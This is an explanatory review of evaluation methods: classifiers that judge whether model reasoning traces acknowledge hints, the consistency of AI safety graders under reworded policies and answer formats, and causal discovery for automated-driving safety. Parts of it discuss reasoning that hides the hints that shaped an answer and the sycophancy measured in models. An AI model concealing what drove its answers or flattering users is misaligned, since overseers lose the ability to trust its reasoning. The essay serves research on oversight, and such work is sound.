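| | Sonnet accepted | Sonnet rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline accepted | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
| Pipeline rejected | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

They agreed on 1,095 + 54 traces, so the observed agreement is

$$p_o = \frac{1095+54}{2034} = 0.565$$

Two raters who handed out verdicts at random, in the same proportions as these classifiers, would both accept some traces and both reject some others by luck. Their expected agreement is

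$$p_e = \frac{1978}{2034}\cdot\frac{1097}{2034} + \frac{56}{2034}\cdot\frac{937}{2034} = 0.537$$

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.565-0.537}{1-0.537} \approx 0.06$$

The verdicts were related, even though kappa is close to zero. The pipeline accepted 881 more traces than Sonnet did, so the two had to disagree on at least 881. Given that difference, the maximum possible kappa was 0.064, which would have required Sonnet to accept none of the traces that the pipeline rejected. The actual value is very close to that maximum because Sonnet accepted only two of those 56 traces. If the verdicts had been unrelated, it would have accepted about 30.

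Kappa for the earlier-answer hint is also low, at 0.11, but the totals would have allowed up to 0.40, so the classifiers disagree about which traces to accept as well as how many.

### Tool error or different definitions

The 883 traces that only the pipeline accepted have two possible explanations. The tools may be testing for the same property, with at least one of them getting it wrong, or they may be testing for different properties, in which case both could be right.

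Young favours the explanation that the classifiers test for different things. The pattern matcher checks whether a trace mentions the hint, while Sonnet checks whether the trace presents the hint as a reason for the answer. Young's example is a trace that notes the professor's suggestion of B, analyses the chemistry and also arrives at B. The pattern matcher accepts this trace because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet rejects it because it gives the chemistry as the reason for the answer. Sonnet's prompt, which the companion paper prints in full, excludes hints that the model mentions only to dismiss, question or independently verify.

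The one-sided split of 883 to 2 fits this account well. A trace that presents the hint as a reason has to refer to it somehow, so a tool that checks for dependence should accept a subset of the traces accepted by a tool that checks for mentions, and this is almost exactly what happened on the professor hint. Random mistakes would have produced more disagreement in the other direction.

But tools can also err mostly in one direction. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, labelled 100 traces by hand and compared two AI graders with those labels. Their figures imply that they found an acknowledged hint in 16 of the traces. GPT-4o missed 12 of those 16 and wrongly accepted one other, so its errors were mostly in one direction even though all the labels were meant to follow a single definition. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b accepted 14 traces, close to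 the right total, but only five of them correctly. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), human annotators moved most of the traces in one of an AI grader's categories to another category, including all 31 that they sampled of one type. One-sided disagreement is therefore evidence against random error, but much weaker evidence against error in general.

Young's own data also contain signs of tool error. The panel in the pipeline received the same prompt as Sonnet, but only for the traces without a pattern match. It rejected 1,791 of them, and Sonnet accepted 722 (40%) of those. Because both used the same definition, one of them must have been wrong about each of the 722, unless the definition is too vague to settle the case. The panel received at most 4,000 characters of each trace and Sonnet up to 8,000, so some of the disagreements may be due to acknowledgements that appeared only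 in Sonnet's input.

Sonnet probably made mistakes too. Young describes a trace in which the model picks the answer "most consistent with the expected format", which Sonnet generously read as an implicit reference to the metadata hint. The grader prompt may encourage such readings, because it states that the model changed its answer to match the hint. On the metadata hint, Sonnet accepted 297 traces that the pipeline had rejected, and a stricter definition can't explain why it accepted more.

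The difference in definition is therefore the better explanation for most of the professor gap, while tool error matters more for the metadata hint. How much more is unknown, because the study has no human labels. Young considered it infeasible to label all 10,276 traces by hand and checked agreement between the classifiers instead, so the final check on each classifier is another learned tool. A few hundred human labels, drawn mainly from the disputed traces, would help considerably to show which tool applies its definition correctly. They wouldn't show which definition to use, since the labellers would need one before they started. The labellers might also disagree with each other. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of only 0.56 between two people who judged whether a model had analysed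 computer code correctly.

### Would a clear definition remove the problem?

If the classifiers disagree mainly because they use different definitions, researchers could agree on one, or at least stop using one word for several things. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), another companion paper, uses "acknowledgment" to mean only that words related to the hint appear, and "faithfulness" to mean that the trace accurately reflects what drove the output.

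A clear definition helps, but different graders can still produce different results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 open-weight models, four of which Young had also tested, record a decision to tailor an answer to the user's preferences. The paper distinguishes recording this decision from mentioning the preference and from causal dependence, which a reader can't establish from the text alone. Two graders from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, applied identical rubrics to every trace. GPT-5.6-Luna gave a higher rate for all 15 models, and the two graders' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.846.

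The graders' agreement on individual traces was 0.751 on Gwet's AC1, a relative of kappa that lopsided totals distort less. By the same formula, Young's pipeline and Sonnet score 0.58 over all five hints and 0.31 on the professor hint. The tasks and most of the models differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that a shared rubric removes a good part of the disagreement and leaves a steady difference in strictness. (Rewording the rubric for a single grader can also change its verdicts, which the next section covers.)

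The main comparison in that study held when the grader changed. Models recorded the decision less often when they found the preference in retrieved material, such as emails, than when it was in the user's message. This is a good reason to trust differences between conditions within a study more than the absolute rates, at least once someone has checked those differences with a second grader.

Young doubts that any single definition is right, and proposes that studies report a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, along with their full prompts. A range is better than a single figure, and running Sonnet on every trace cost only $48.99. But readers could easily mistake the range for a margin of error. Its two ends largely measure different things, and the true value of either could lie outside it. The range also depends on which classifiers the researcher ran, and if they make the same errors, it may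 be narrow and wrong. Reporting separate rates for mentions and dependence, and checking each against human labels, would be more informative.

Even then, both rates would describe only the text. Zaman and Srivastava took traces that a model had written after seeing a hint, kept those that never mentioned it, and gave them back to the model with the question but without the hint. In many of their settings, including all of those with small models and a professor hint, the trace alone changed the probability of the hinted answer, so the hint had shaped the reasoning without appearing in it. They argue that a missing mention doesn't prove a trace unfaithful, because the trace may only be incomplete.

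The relevant rate depends on the claim it has to support. Li and colleagues propose that every claim about overseeing a model through its reasoning should name the property in question and state which steps the evidence supports and which the researchers assume. If a safety case requires only that a reader notice a professor's opinion was present, the mention rate is enough. If it has to show that the trace reveals why the model answered as it did, it needs at least dependence. For the professor hint, the mention rate is about 97% and the dependence rate about 54%, before allowing for mistakes by either tool.

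## AI graders given different policies, context and answer formats

An AI grader can give different verdicts on the same material, depending on what else is in its prompt. The prompt usually includes a written policy that defines what counts as unsafe, and sometimes background facts. Suppose a bank's policy forbids its AI agent from sharing account details unless the customer has agreed. Moving that exception to the top of the page leaves the rule unchanged, so it shouldn't change any verdicts, but deleting the exception should change some.

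A useful grader has to meet both requirements. Meeting only one is easy, because a grader could stay perfectly stable under rewording by ignoring the policy, or catch every real change by reacting to every edit.

### Rewording a policy

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested graders against three principles, which they call *policy invariance*:

1. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning should not change verdicts.
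2. Making a policy stricter or more lenient should change verdicts in the matching direction.
3. Any unwarranted changes should fall on ambiguous cases, not clear ones.

The study used 500 records of AI agents at work from two public benchmarks, ASSEBench and R-Judge. The 300 from ASSEBench have human labels under both a strict and a lenient standard. Half are clear cases, where the two labels agree, and half are ambiguous. A language model then reworded a standard safety policy in three ways. It changed the syntax, replaced words with others of equal force ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), or moved the exceptions to the front. Three people compared rewrites with the original on six points, such as scope, exceptions and burden of proof. A rewrite passed only if all three found all six points unchanged, and 97% passed the first time.

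Graders also change their verdicts when nothing in the prompt has changed. To allow for this *jitter*, the researchers ran the original prompt three times and subtracted the rate at which those runs disagreed:

$$\text{excess flip rate} = P(\text{flip after rewording}) - P(\text{flip between identical runs})$$

The first four graders in the table are small, cheap models of the kind developers use for bulk grading, and GPT-5.6-sol is a frontier model. The last column gives the share of verdicts that changed when a lenient policy replaced a strict one.

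| Grader | Jitter | Excess flips, all rewordings | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond jitter. Gemini 3 Flash returned many malformed replies, and counting each as a changed verdict would raise its rate from 7.6% to 26.6%.

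The subtraction probably understates the excess for the noisier graders. Weng and colleagues treat the majority of the three ordinary runs as the original verdict, but they measure jitter between pairs of runs. When the runs split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, while only one run in three departs from the majority. Pairwise jitter can therefore be up to twice the right baseline. GPT-5.4-mini's true excess could be from 1.1% to about 4.5%, and GPT-5.6-sol's from −0.8% to about 2.4%.

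For the third principle, the researchers measured the share of each grader's flips that were "unreasonable", meaning that they happened on clear cases after a rewording that kept the meaning. The share ranged from 18% for GPT-5.4-mini to 43% for DeepSeek. If flips were random, it would be about 30%, because three of the five kinds of rewrite keep the meaning and half of the ASSEBench sample is clear. DeepSeek therefore did worse than random, GPT-5.4-mini did better, and GPT-5.6-sol, at 31%, did about the same. Yet the paper rates GPT-5.6-sol "fragile", with an overall score of 0.54 out of 1, and the whole deduction comes from that 31%.

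In the paper's example of an unreasonable flip, an agent correctly refuses a plainly illegal request. The grader labels the refusal unsafe on every ordinary run, but safe when the policy is reworded to put its exceptions first. The stable verdict therefore seems to be wrong, and the rewording seems to have corrected it.

A grader's stability also does not carry over from one policy to another. When the researchers repeated the test with a second base policy, GPT-5.4-mini's excess flip rate went from the smallest of the four small graders to the largest.

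### Changing what a policy means

The lenient policy covered the same risks as the strict one but set a higher threshold, for example "clear and significant violations" instead of "any violation". Across the five graders, 515 of the 516 changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe, so the policy's wording clearly affected the verdicts.

Weng and colleagues conclude that graders respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". That conclusion is too strong for this large change, which altered at least three times as many verdicts as any rewording did. It fits small changes better. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" changes a rule's meaning, yet for all four small graders it altered fewer verdicts than relocating the exceptions did. Someone who edits one clause of a policy and sees the harm rate shift therefore can't assume that the new meaning caused the shift.

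The direction of the flips doesn't show whether the right verdicts changed, or whether enough of them did. Alloula and colleagues could check this because people had recorded the harm category and severity of each prompt in their main dataset, which was enough to determine the correct label under any new policy. They gave 13 graders a standard policy and two altered ones. One altered policy made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of a harm category unsafe, even a question about where to find help with self-harm.

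On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the altered policies should have changed over 15% of the verdicts, but the graders changed about 5%, and their accuracy fell by up to 15 points. The graders were about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one, so good agreement with human labels under a conventional policy is no evidence that a grader uses that policy.

Two further tests suggest that the graders can follow instructions but are less likely to follow ones that conflict with their safety training. When the policy declared only ball sports unsafe, most graders made no mistakes, but the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misjudged 15% to 45% of the harmful material, which this policy classed as safe. The researchers also kept the altered definitions but removed every mention of safety and renamed the two verdicts "1" and "2". The graders then changed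 their verdicts more than twice as often, and their accuracy rose, though they still did not fully follow the policies.

Renaming the labels is easy, so it is probably worth trying for anyone with an unusual policy. Alloula and colleagues warn that a more adaptable, or *steerable*, grader is also more vulnerable to incorrect information. They found no consistent relationship between steerability and accuracy, so a developer who picks the most accurate grader on a standard benchmark may get one that doesn't follow the developer's own rules.

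These graders look much more rigid than those in the strict-to-lenient test, but the results are compatible. A lenient threshold is still a conventional safety policy, and half of the ASSEBench sample consisted of cases where the threshold mattered. A policy that calls all talk of self-harm safe, by contrast, contradicts the judgments developers train into their models.

Graders made better use of new facts. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English prompts with slang and events from after July 2024, which most of the graders had probably not seen in training. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful prompts found, by 0.06. On the multilingual prompts, explaining regional terms did not consistently help, probably because most graders already knew them. Irrelevant explanations had little negative effect on either set.

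### Regulated advice, languages and writing styles

A policy can also name a kind of harm that graders don't readily treat as harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), a study by Canada's National Research Council and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, compared 300 requests for advice or automated decisions in regulated fields, such as whether to grant a loan, with 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o mini answered all of them, and six graders gave yes-or-no verdicts on six criteria.

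The table shows how well the graders agreed with one another on the English answers. Each cell gives raw agreement, then Krippendorff's alpha, which works like Cohen's kappa but handles more than two raters.

| Criterion | Regulated advice | Violence and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | 74%, −0.04 | 92%, 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90%, 0.19 | 90%, 0.78 |
| Is it a refusal? | 99.8%, 0.40 | 95%, 0.90 |
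| Does it give enough warnings? | 82%, 0.13 | 81%, 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77%, 0.54 | 77%, 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85%, 0.19 | 54%, 0.03 |

On regulated advice, the graders agreed about safety no better than chance, and the same was true in all five other languages. Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The grading prompt's examples of unsafe content include advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance can do damage. Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore arguably applied the definition most faithfully, but a majority vote would have overruled it. This looks like the rigidity Alloula and colleagues found, although here nobody had set out to write an unusual policy.

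The better agreement on violence offers limited reassurance. GPT-4o mini refused most of those requests or answered with a standard disclaimer, so the graders mainly had to recognise refusals. The study also has no human reference labels to check whether the graders were right about either subject.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also checked whether each grader gave the same verdict when an answer's language or style changed. They translated the answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and had GPT-4o mini rewrite each regulated answer in ten styles. One answer was a single sentence predicting the credit score of a woman in Nairobi. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the English version safe but the Hindi translation unsafe because it had no disclaimer, although the English version had none either. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict.

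A grader can have high self-agreement simply because it gives nearly every answer the same verdict. GPT-4o mini gave every regulated answer the same safety verdict in all six languages, so its verdicts were perfectly consistent but couldn't show which answers were worse. Across the ten styles, Command A's safety verdicts matched 98% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.08 because nearly all the verdicts were the same. Haiku's verdicts matched less often, at 85%, but its alpha was higher, at 0.65.

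Some of the changed verdicts may have been correct. Two of the ten styles made the endorsement stronger or more cautious, and a hedged recommendation about a loan can be safer than a confident one. Weng and colleagues' annotators certified that their rewritten policies were equivalent to the originals, but nobody did this for these rewrites. The researchers also ran the graders at their default temperature, which controls randomness, and did not measure how much verdicts varied when the same text was graded again. An unknown part of the inconsistency would therefore have appeared without any rewriting.

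### Multiple-choice and open answers

A safety score can change because the evaluated system behaved differently or because the grader judged the same behaviour differently. A safety score such as the attack success rate is an average of verdicts, $g_c(f_s(x))$, where $f_s(x)$ is the system's answer to question $x$ under settings $s$, and $g_c$ gives the grader's verdict on that answer under configuration $c$.

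Weng et al. and Alloula et al. kept the graded material fixed and varied only $c$, so every change they found came from the grader. Switching a test from multiple choice to open answers changes $s$, and usually $c$ too, because a program can read off a chosen letter but can't judge a paragraph.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured the effects of answer format and of *scaffolds*, the software that developers wrap around a model to organise its work. Gringras preregistered the main study, publicly filing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The study covers 60,112 scored answers from six models, which took four safety benchmarks directly and through three scaffolds. Gringras also logged departures from the plan, such as changing the main statistical model, adding a sixth AI model, and replacing questions meant to test *sycophancy* (telling users what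 they want to hear) after finding that those questions tested factual knowledge about AI.

Two of the scaffolds lowered the pooled safety rate by only 0.8 points, but the third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to the model in a separate call, and combines the results. Splitting the question usually removed the multiple-choice options, so Gringras suspected that the change in answer format caused the larger drop.

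Gringras fixed the design of the format test in advance but did not preregister it. Five models answered 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats, both directly and through a simple scaffold that kept each question whole. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, and Gemini 3 Flash graded the open-ended ones.

| What the questions test | Multiple choice | Open answers | Difference |
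|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The answer format also changed which model scored highest. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.1% in multiple choice, but with open answers Opus scored 75.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%.

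These differences may reflect the grading as well as the models' behaviour. A model may be less sycophantic when the flattering option isn't listed, or Gemini 3 Flash may grade more leniently than an answer key. The lower scores on general knowledge show that it wasn't lenient about everything, but each benchmark had its own grading prompt, so it could still have been lenient about sycophancy.

Gringras did use a second grader on a different set of answers. In the main study, Gemini 3 Flash graded one benchmark, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Opus 4.6 regraded 3,975 rows of that data, which included some duplicates and contained 3,496 distinct answers. The two graders agreed on 94.7% of the 3,451 rows that allowed a valid comparison, with a kappa of 0.86. Leaving out Opus's verdicts on its own answers raised kappa to 0.88. But when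 GPT-5.2 rescored a small sample from the same benchmark, weighted towards longer answers, kappa was 0.49.

None of this validates the grading of the open answers in the format test. The main check on that grading was another language model's review of 30 answers about social bias, which found no lenient verdicts. Gringras acknowledges that blind human rescoring would be a stronger check. If people labeled a sample of the open sycophancy answers and also found about 53% free of sycophancy, the change would be in the models' answers rather than in the grading.

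Another part of the study changed only the grader. Gringras scored the same 11,622 refusal-benchmark answers with Gemini 3 Flash and with a search for refusal phrases, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.35. Relying on the phrase search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the paper's five exploratory findings. For example, the phrase search flagged 39.3% of intermediate steps as leaking harmful information, while the AI grader flagged 4.4%.

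In a separate test, Gringras put the missing options back into the map-reduce prompts and scored everything with the same program. Four of the five models regained 40% to 91% of the lost score, and Llama 4 regained none. Because the scoring rule was constant, the score differences here came from changes in the models' answers. Much of the apparent loss of safety occurred because the prompts had left out information about the question.

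### Specification curves

With this many settings, a researcher could run several analyses and publish the most striking one. A *specification curve* is a defence that Gringras borrows from psychology. It works as follows:

1. List every choice in the analysis on which competent researchers could reasonably differ, along with the defensible options for each.
2. Form all the sensible combinations. Each combination is a specification.
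3. Run the full analysis once per specification.
4. Sort the results and plot all of them, marking below each point which options produced it.
5. Look at how widely the results spread, whether any change sign, and which choices move them most.

Gringras's main curve varies three choices, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications. Each specification uses all four benchmarks or leaves out one of two particular benchmarks, uses all six models or leaves out one of two particular models, and counts unreadable answers as unsafe or drops them. Each produces an odds ratio, the odds of a safe answer with the scaffold divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 means that the scaffold made safe answers less likely. For map-reduce, the ratio ranged from 0.51 to 0.73, and all 18 results were statistically significant.

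A broader exploratory curve varies nine choices across 384 specifications, 256 of which include map-reduce. The odds ratio was below 1 in 249 of those 256. Results were less consistent for the scaffold that adds a second AI agent as a critic. Gringras's main analysis found a small but significant drop in safety, while about 74% of the specifications in the broader curve gave a significant improvement. A researcher who ran only one of these analyses could have honestly reported either a drop or an improvement.

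The 18 agreeing results all reuse the same answers and verdicts, so they are not independent confirmations. The curve also covers only the choices that someone thought to include. In the plan, Gringras listed 29 choices and promised 1,000 to 2,000 specifications. None of the main curve's three choices concerns the grader, so the curve's consistency is not evidence that the grader was right.

An error that every specification shares will not show up in the spread. In a side test of commercial agent software, Gringras's scoring program searched for a single capital letter and sometimes mistook the word "I", as in "I can determine that", for the model's answer. This produced a 48-point gap between two products, which fell to 15 points after the fix. In the same test, another bug left the answer options out of the prompts, so no model ever chose "unknown", and the software appeared to make models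 far more biased. The specification curve did not detect the scoring bug, and Gringras found both bugs by reading the prompts and answers.

Specification curve analysis would also suit AI graders, since their wording, label names and underlying model could each reasonably be chosen differently. Regrading saved answers is cheaper than collecting new ones. All the specifications in one curve would need policies with the same meaning, because a strict policy and a lenient one define harm differently and should give different harm rates. Plotting a separate curve for each policy would test the grader, which should give similar harm rates within each curve and clearly different rates between curves.

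## Learned causal models in the safety analysis of automated driving

A learned causal model produces a diagram of what causes what. Engineers who assess automated cars want such diagrams because detection software fails under combinations of weather, light and traffic, and a safety argument has to show which of those conditions are responsible. The diagrams are harder to check than an AI grader's verdict, which a person can check against the text, because there is usually no correct diagram to compare them with.

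### Observing a condition and setting it

A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow, or edge, from each direct cause to its effect. The arrows cannot form a loop. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) starts with a graph of three variables. Weather affects luminance (how brightly lit an object is), and both affect whether a camera-based detector misses the object. Adding probabilities for each variable given its causes turns the graph into a *causal Bayesian network*. The paper's probabilities are illustrative and do not come from a real car.

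Anyone with driving records can look up how often the detector missed brightly lit objects, which is the probability $P(\text{miss} \mid L=\text{high})$. An *intervention* is different. It asks how often the detector would miss objects if engineers made all of them bright and left the weather alone, which is written $P(\text{miss} \mid do(L=\text{high}))$. In the graph, this means deleting the arrow from weather to luminance. If the graph is right and the records include the weather $W$, nobody has to run the experiment, because the answer follows from the records:

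$$P(\text{miss} \mid do(L=\ell)) = \sum_{w} P(\text{miss} \mid L=\ell, W=w)\,P(W=w)$$

The probabilities in the paper give these miss rates:

| Luminance | Objects that happened to have it | If every object had it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

Setting every object to high luminance would give the worst detection performance of any luminance level, even though high-luminance objects have the best performance in the records. Weather is a *confounder*, a common cause of luminance and detection performance, and it makes high luminance look more helpful than it is. The detector does well in sunshine at any luminance, and 82.5% of the high-luminance objects appeared in sunshine, compared with 60% of all objects.

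An engineer who relied on the records would add a step that brightens each image before detection. Gansch and colleagues calculate that this would raise the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, whereas shifting images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%. These changes are small, but the engineer's safety case would wrongly list brightening as a measure that reduces risk.

### Fault trees and the experts' share

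Safety engineers already use *fault trees* for this work. A fault tree is a standard diagram with a failure at the top and, below it, the basic faults that lead to it, combined with AND and OR. The usual calculations assume that each basic fault is either present or absent and that the faults occur independently.

In a larger example, Gansch and colleagues model a car with two sensors. The car rarely misses an object unless both sensors miss it. The first sensor has trouble with small objects and with *occlusion*, when something blocks the view. The second has trouble with dense traffic and distant objects. A fault tree treats these four conditions as independent, but dense traffic also causes occlusion, so it can affect both sensors at once and lead to the kind of joint failure that engineers fit a second sensor to avoid.

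In the network, heavy traffic makes a miss 9.6 times as likely as light traffic does. About 82% of the increase comes through the second sensor alone and 2% through occlusion alone. That leaves some 16% that arises only when traffic affects both sensors together, and the tree has no path for it. The tree is also too optimistic about the remedy. It implies that without dense traffic the car would never miss an object, while in the network the miss rate falls by a factor of 3.6. (Part of that difference comes from the tree's perfect AND and OR gates, which the network softens by a few percent.)

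The miss rate among objects with a clear view is lower than the average by a factor of 2.49, but removing all occlusion would lower the average by a factor of only 1.97. This difference is also due to confounding, because clear views tend to occur in light traffic, which itself lowers the miss rate.

All of these results depend on having the right arrows. Gansch and colleagues recommend that experts draw the arrows and that data supply the probabilities, which experts estimate less reliably. An expert can defend an arrow by explaining the mechanism, for example that light affects a camera and a missed detection does not change the light. A correlation between luminance and misses does not show which way the arrow points. The paper makes a good case for causal reasoning, but it leaves learning the arrows from data to future work, so it does not show that an algorithm could find the graph.

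### How the PC algorithm finds a graph

Learning the arrows from data is called *causal discovery*. One of the oldest methods is PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who published it in 1991. It works like this:

1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected line.
2. Test each pair for independence, and delete the line if the test finds no dependence.
3. Repeat the tests on the remaining pairs while holding one other variable fixed, then two, and so on. Delete a line as soon as one test finds no dependence, and record which variables were fixed at the time.
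4. Look for chains A – B – C in which A and C have no line between them. If B was not among the fixed variables when PC deleted the line between A and C, point both arrows at B.
5. Direct any other line whose direction follows from the arrows so far and the ban on loops. Leave the rest undirected.

Step 4 works because two causes of the same effect can be independent of each other. If B were instead a common cause of A and C, or a step between them, A and C would normally be dependent until B was held fixed.

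Each test produces a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the one in the data if the two variables were independent. The user chooses a *significance level*, and PC keeps a line only if every p-value for that pair is below that level.

### A night speed limit at two significance levels

Suppose a company has records of darkness, rain, whether the wipers were on, and whether the car failed to detect a pedestrian. The example and its numbers are invented.

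| Pair | Held fixed | Highest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness and rain | Nothing | 0.60 |
| Darkness and wipers | Nothing | 0.71 |
| Wipers and missed pedestrians | Rain | 0.45 |
| Darkness and missed pedestrians | Nothing | 0.03 |
| Rain and wipers | Any | Below 0.001 |
| Rain and missed pedestrians | Any | Below 0.001 |

At a significance level of 0.05, PC deletes the first three lines and keeps the others. Darkness and rain both connect to missed pedestrians but not to each other, so step 4 points both arrows at missed pedestrians. The line between rain and wipers stays undirected because the data fit either direction equally well, although any driver knows that rain leads to wiper use.

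At the stricter level of 0.01, PC also deletes the line between darkness and missed pedestrians. Step 4 then no longer has two arrows to point at missed pedestrians, so the line from rain loses its direction. The graph no longer shows darkness as a cause of missed pedestrians, and it leaves open whether rain is one.

With the first graph, a safety case would argue that darkness makes the car miss pedestrians and that it therefore needs a lower speed limit at night. With the second, the same company could argue that darkness has no effect on detection and that no night limit is necessary. (Whether slower driving would prevent injuries is a further causal claim, and testing it would require speed in the graph.)

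A p-value of 0.03 can accompany a large effect. The company would get about that value if the car missed 30 of 1,000 pedestrians by day and 49 of 1,000 at night, which is 63% more misses at night. With twice as many encounters and the same rates, the p-value would be about 0.002 and the line would stay at both the 0.05 and 0.01 levels. Whether it stays therefore depends on how far the cars have driven as well as on the effect of darkness. If the true rates were 3% and 4.9%, a test on 2,000 encounters would wrongly delete the line about 40% of the time at the 0.05 level and about two thirds of the time at 0.01.

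In most research, a stricter significance level is the cautious choice because it guards against reporting effects that don't exist. But in the PC algorithm, a stricter level removes possible causes of harm from the graph, and a reader can easily mistake a missing arrow for proof that a condition is safe.

PC can also go wrong with unlimited data, because it assumes that the records include every common cause of the variables and that no two effects cancel out. Suppose the car usually switches to a more sensitive detection mode in the dark, and the mode exactly offsets the effect of darkness. Misses are then equally common by day and night, so PC deletes the line between darkness and misses in step 2. An engineer might conclude that darkness is harmless and remove the mode, which would make misses more common at night.

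### Two studies from 2023

Researchers usually study sensitivity to settings on simulated data, where they know the true graph. *Robustness of Algorithms for Causal Structure Learning to Hyperparameter Choice* (Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke, 2023) concludes that settings play an important role. *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (Montagna, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) reports "remarkable stability". The two findings come from different comparisons, so they need not conflict.

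Machlanski and colleagues ran eight algorithms, including PC, over a grid of settings. For PC, they varied the significance level from 0.001 to 0.5. They measured errors by *structural Hamming distance*, the number of edges that must be added, removed or directed differently to get the true graph. Default settings came fairly close to the best ones, but the worst settings could produce far more errors, mostly by adding false edges. The settings also affected which algorithm did best. On sparse, nonlinear data with 20 variables, CAM did best when every algorithm had its best settings, and LiNGAM did best when every algorithm had its worst.

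Montagna and colleagues compared only default settings with the best ones, and they tried significance levels no higher than 0.1. For graphs with at least 10 variables, the median difference in F1 score for edges was generally below 0.1. Both teams therefore found that defaults do nearly as well as the best settings, but only Machlanski's team examined how bad the results could get.

A difference of 0.1 in F1 score is small as an average over a whole graph, but it can change the safety argument completely. If the true graph has ten edges, an algorithm that finds eight of them and adds two false ones scores 0.8, and one that finds seven and adds three scores 0.7. The lost edge could be the one from darkness to missed pedestrians. A safety case that relies on a particular edge needs evidence of how often that edge appears or disappears, which neither study measured.

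The studies suggest which errors to expect. With the best settings, Machlanski and colleagues found almost no false edges in small, sparse graphs, and most of the remaining errors were missing edges. They conclude that one can trust the edges in such a graph, but not the absence of an edge. However, they needed the true graph to identify the best settings. Montagna and colleagues add that extra edges need not bias later estimates of effect strength, as long as the algorithm has put causes before effects. Both points favour a looser significance level when the purpose is to find hazards. If the level is too loose, though, the graph will link every variable to every other and rule nothing out.

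An unsuitable algorithm can perform poorly even with well-chosen settings. In Montagna's tests on dense graphs with 20 variables, the PC algorithm did worse than a random baseline, although the researchers had used the true graph to choose its significance level.

### Driving records are time series

A car's records are a sequence of measurements, and an event at one moment can take effect several steps later. Algorithms for such data have an extra setting for the longest delay (*lag*) they consider.

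In *TCD-Arena*, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) ran ten methods about 30 million times on data with 33 kinds of flaw, such as measurement noise, missing values and hidden common causes. Their main score is the number of errors divided by the number of true edges, so lower is better and an empty graph would score 1. The table gives average scores for delayed effects. In the last column, the true lag was three or four steps, but the method could look back only one or two.

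| Method | Best settings | Average over settings | Lag too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARLiNGAM | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.784 |
| GVAR | 0.424 | 0.515 | 0.782 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.445 | 0.507 | 0.789 |
| NTS-NOTEARS | 0.445 | 0.634 | 0.804 |
| Plain correlation | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.814 |

NTS-NOTEARS ties for third of ten methods with its best settings but comes last, behind plain correlation, when averaged over all the settings tried. VARLiNGAM performs about the same either way. But every method in the table, including VARLiNGAM, does badly when the lag limit is too short. If a car records ten measurements a second, a limit of two steps excludes any effect that takes longer than 0.2 seconds. Setting the limit too high did much less harm, raising VARLiNGAM's score only to 0.429.

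These figures probably understate the problem. For each result, Stein and colleagues used the edge threshold that gave the fewest errors against the true graph. This allows a fair comparison of methods, but an engineer has no true graph to choose a threshold with, so the scores leave out the kind of sensitivity seen in the night-driving example.

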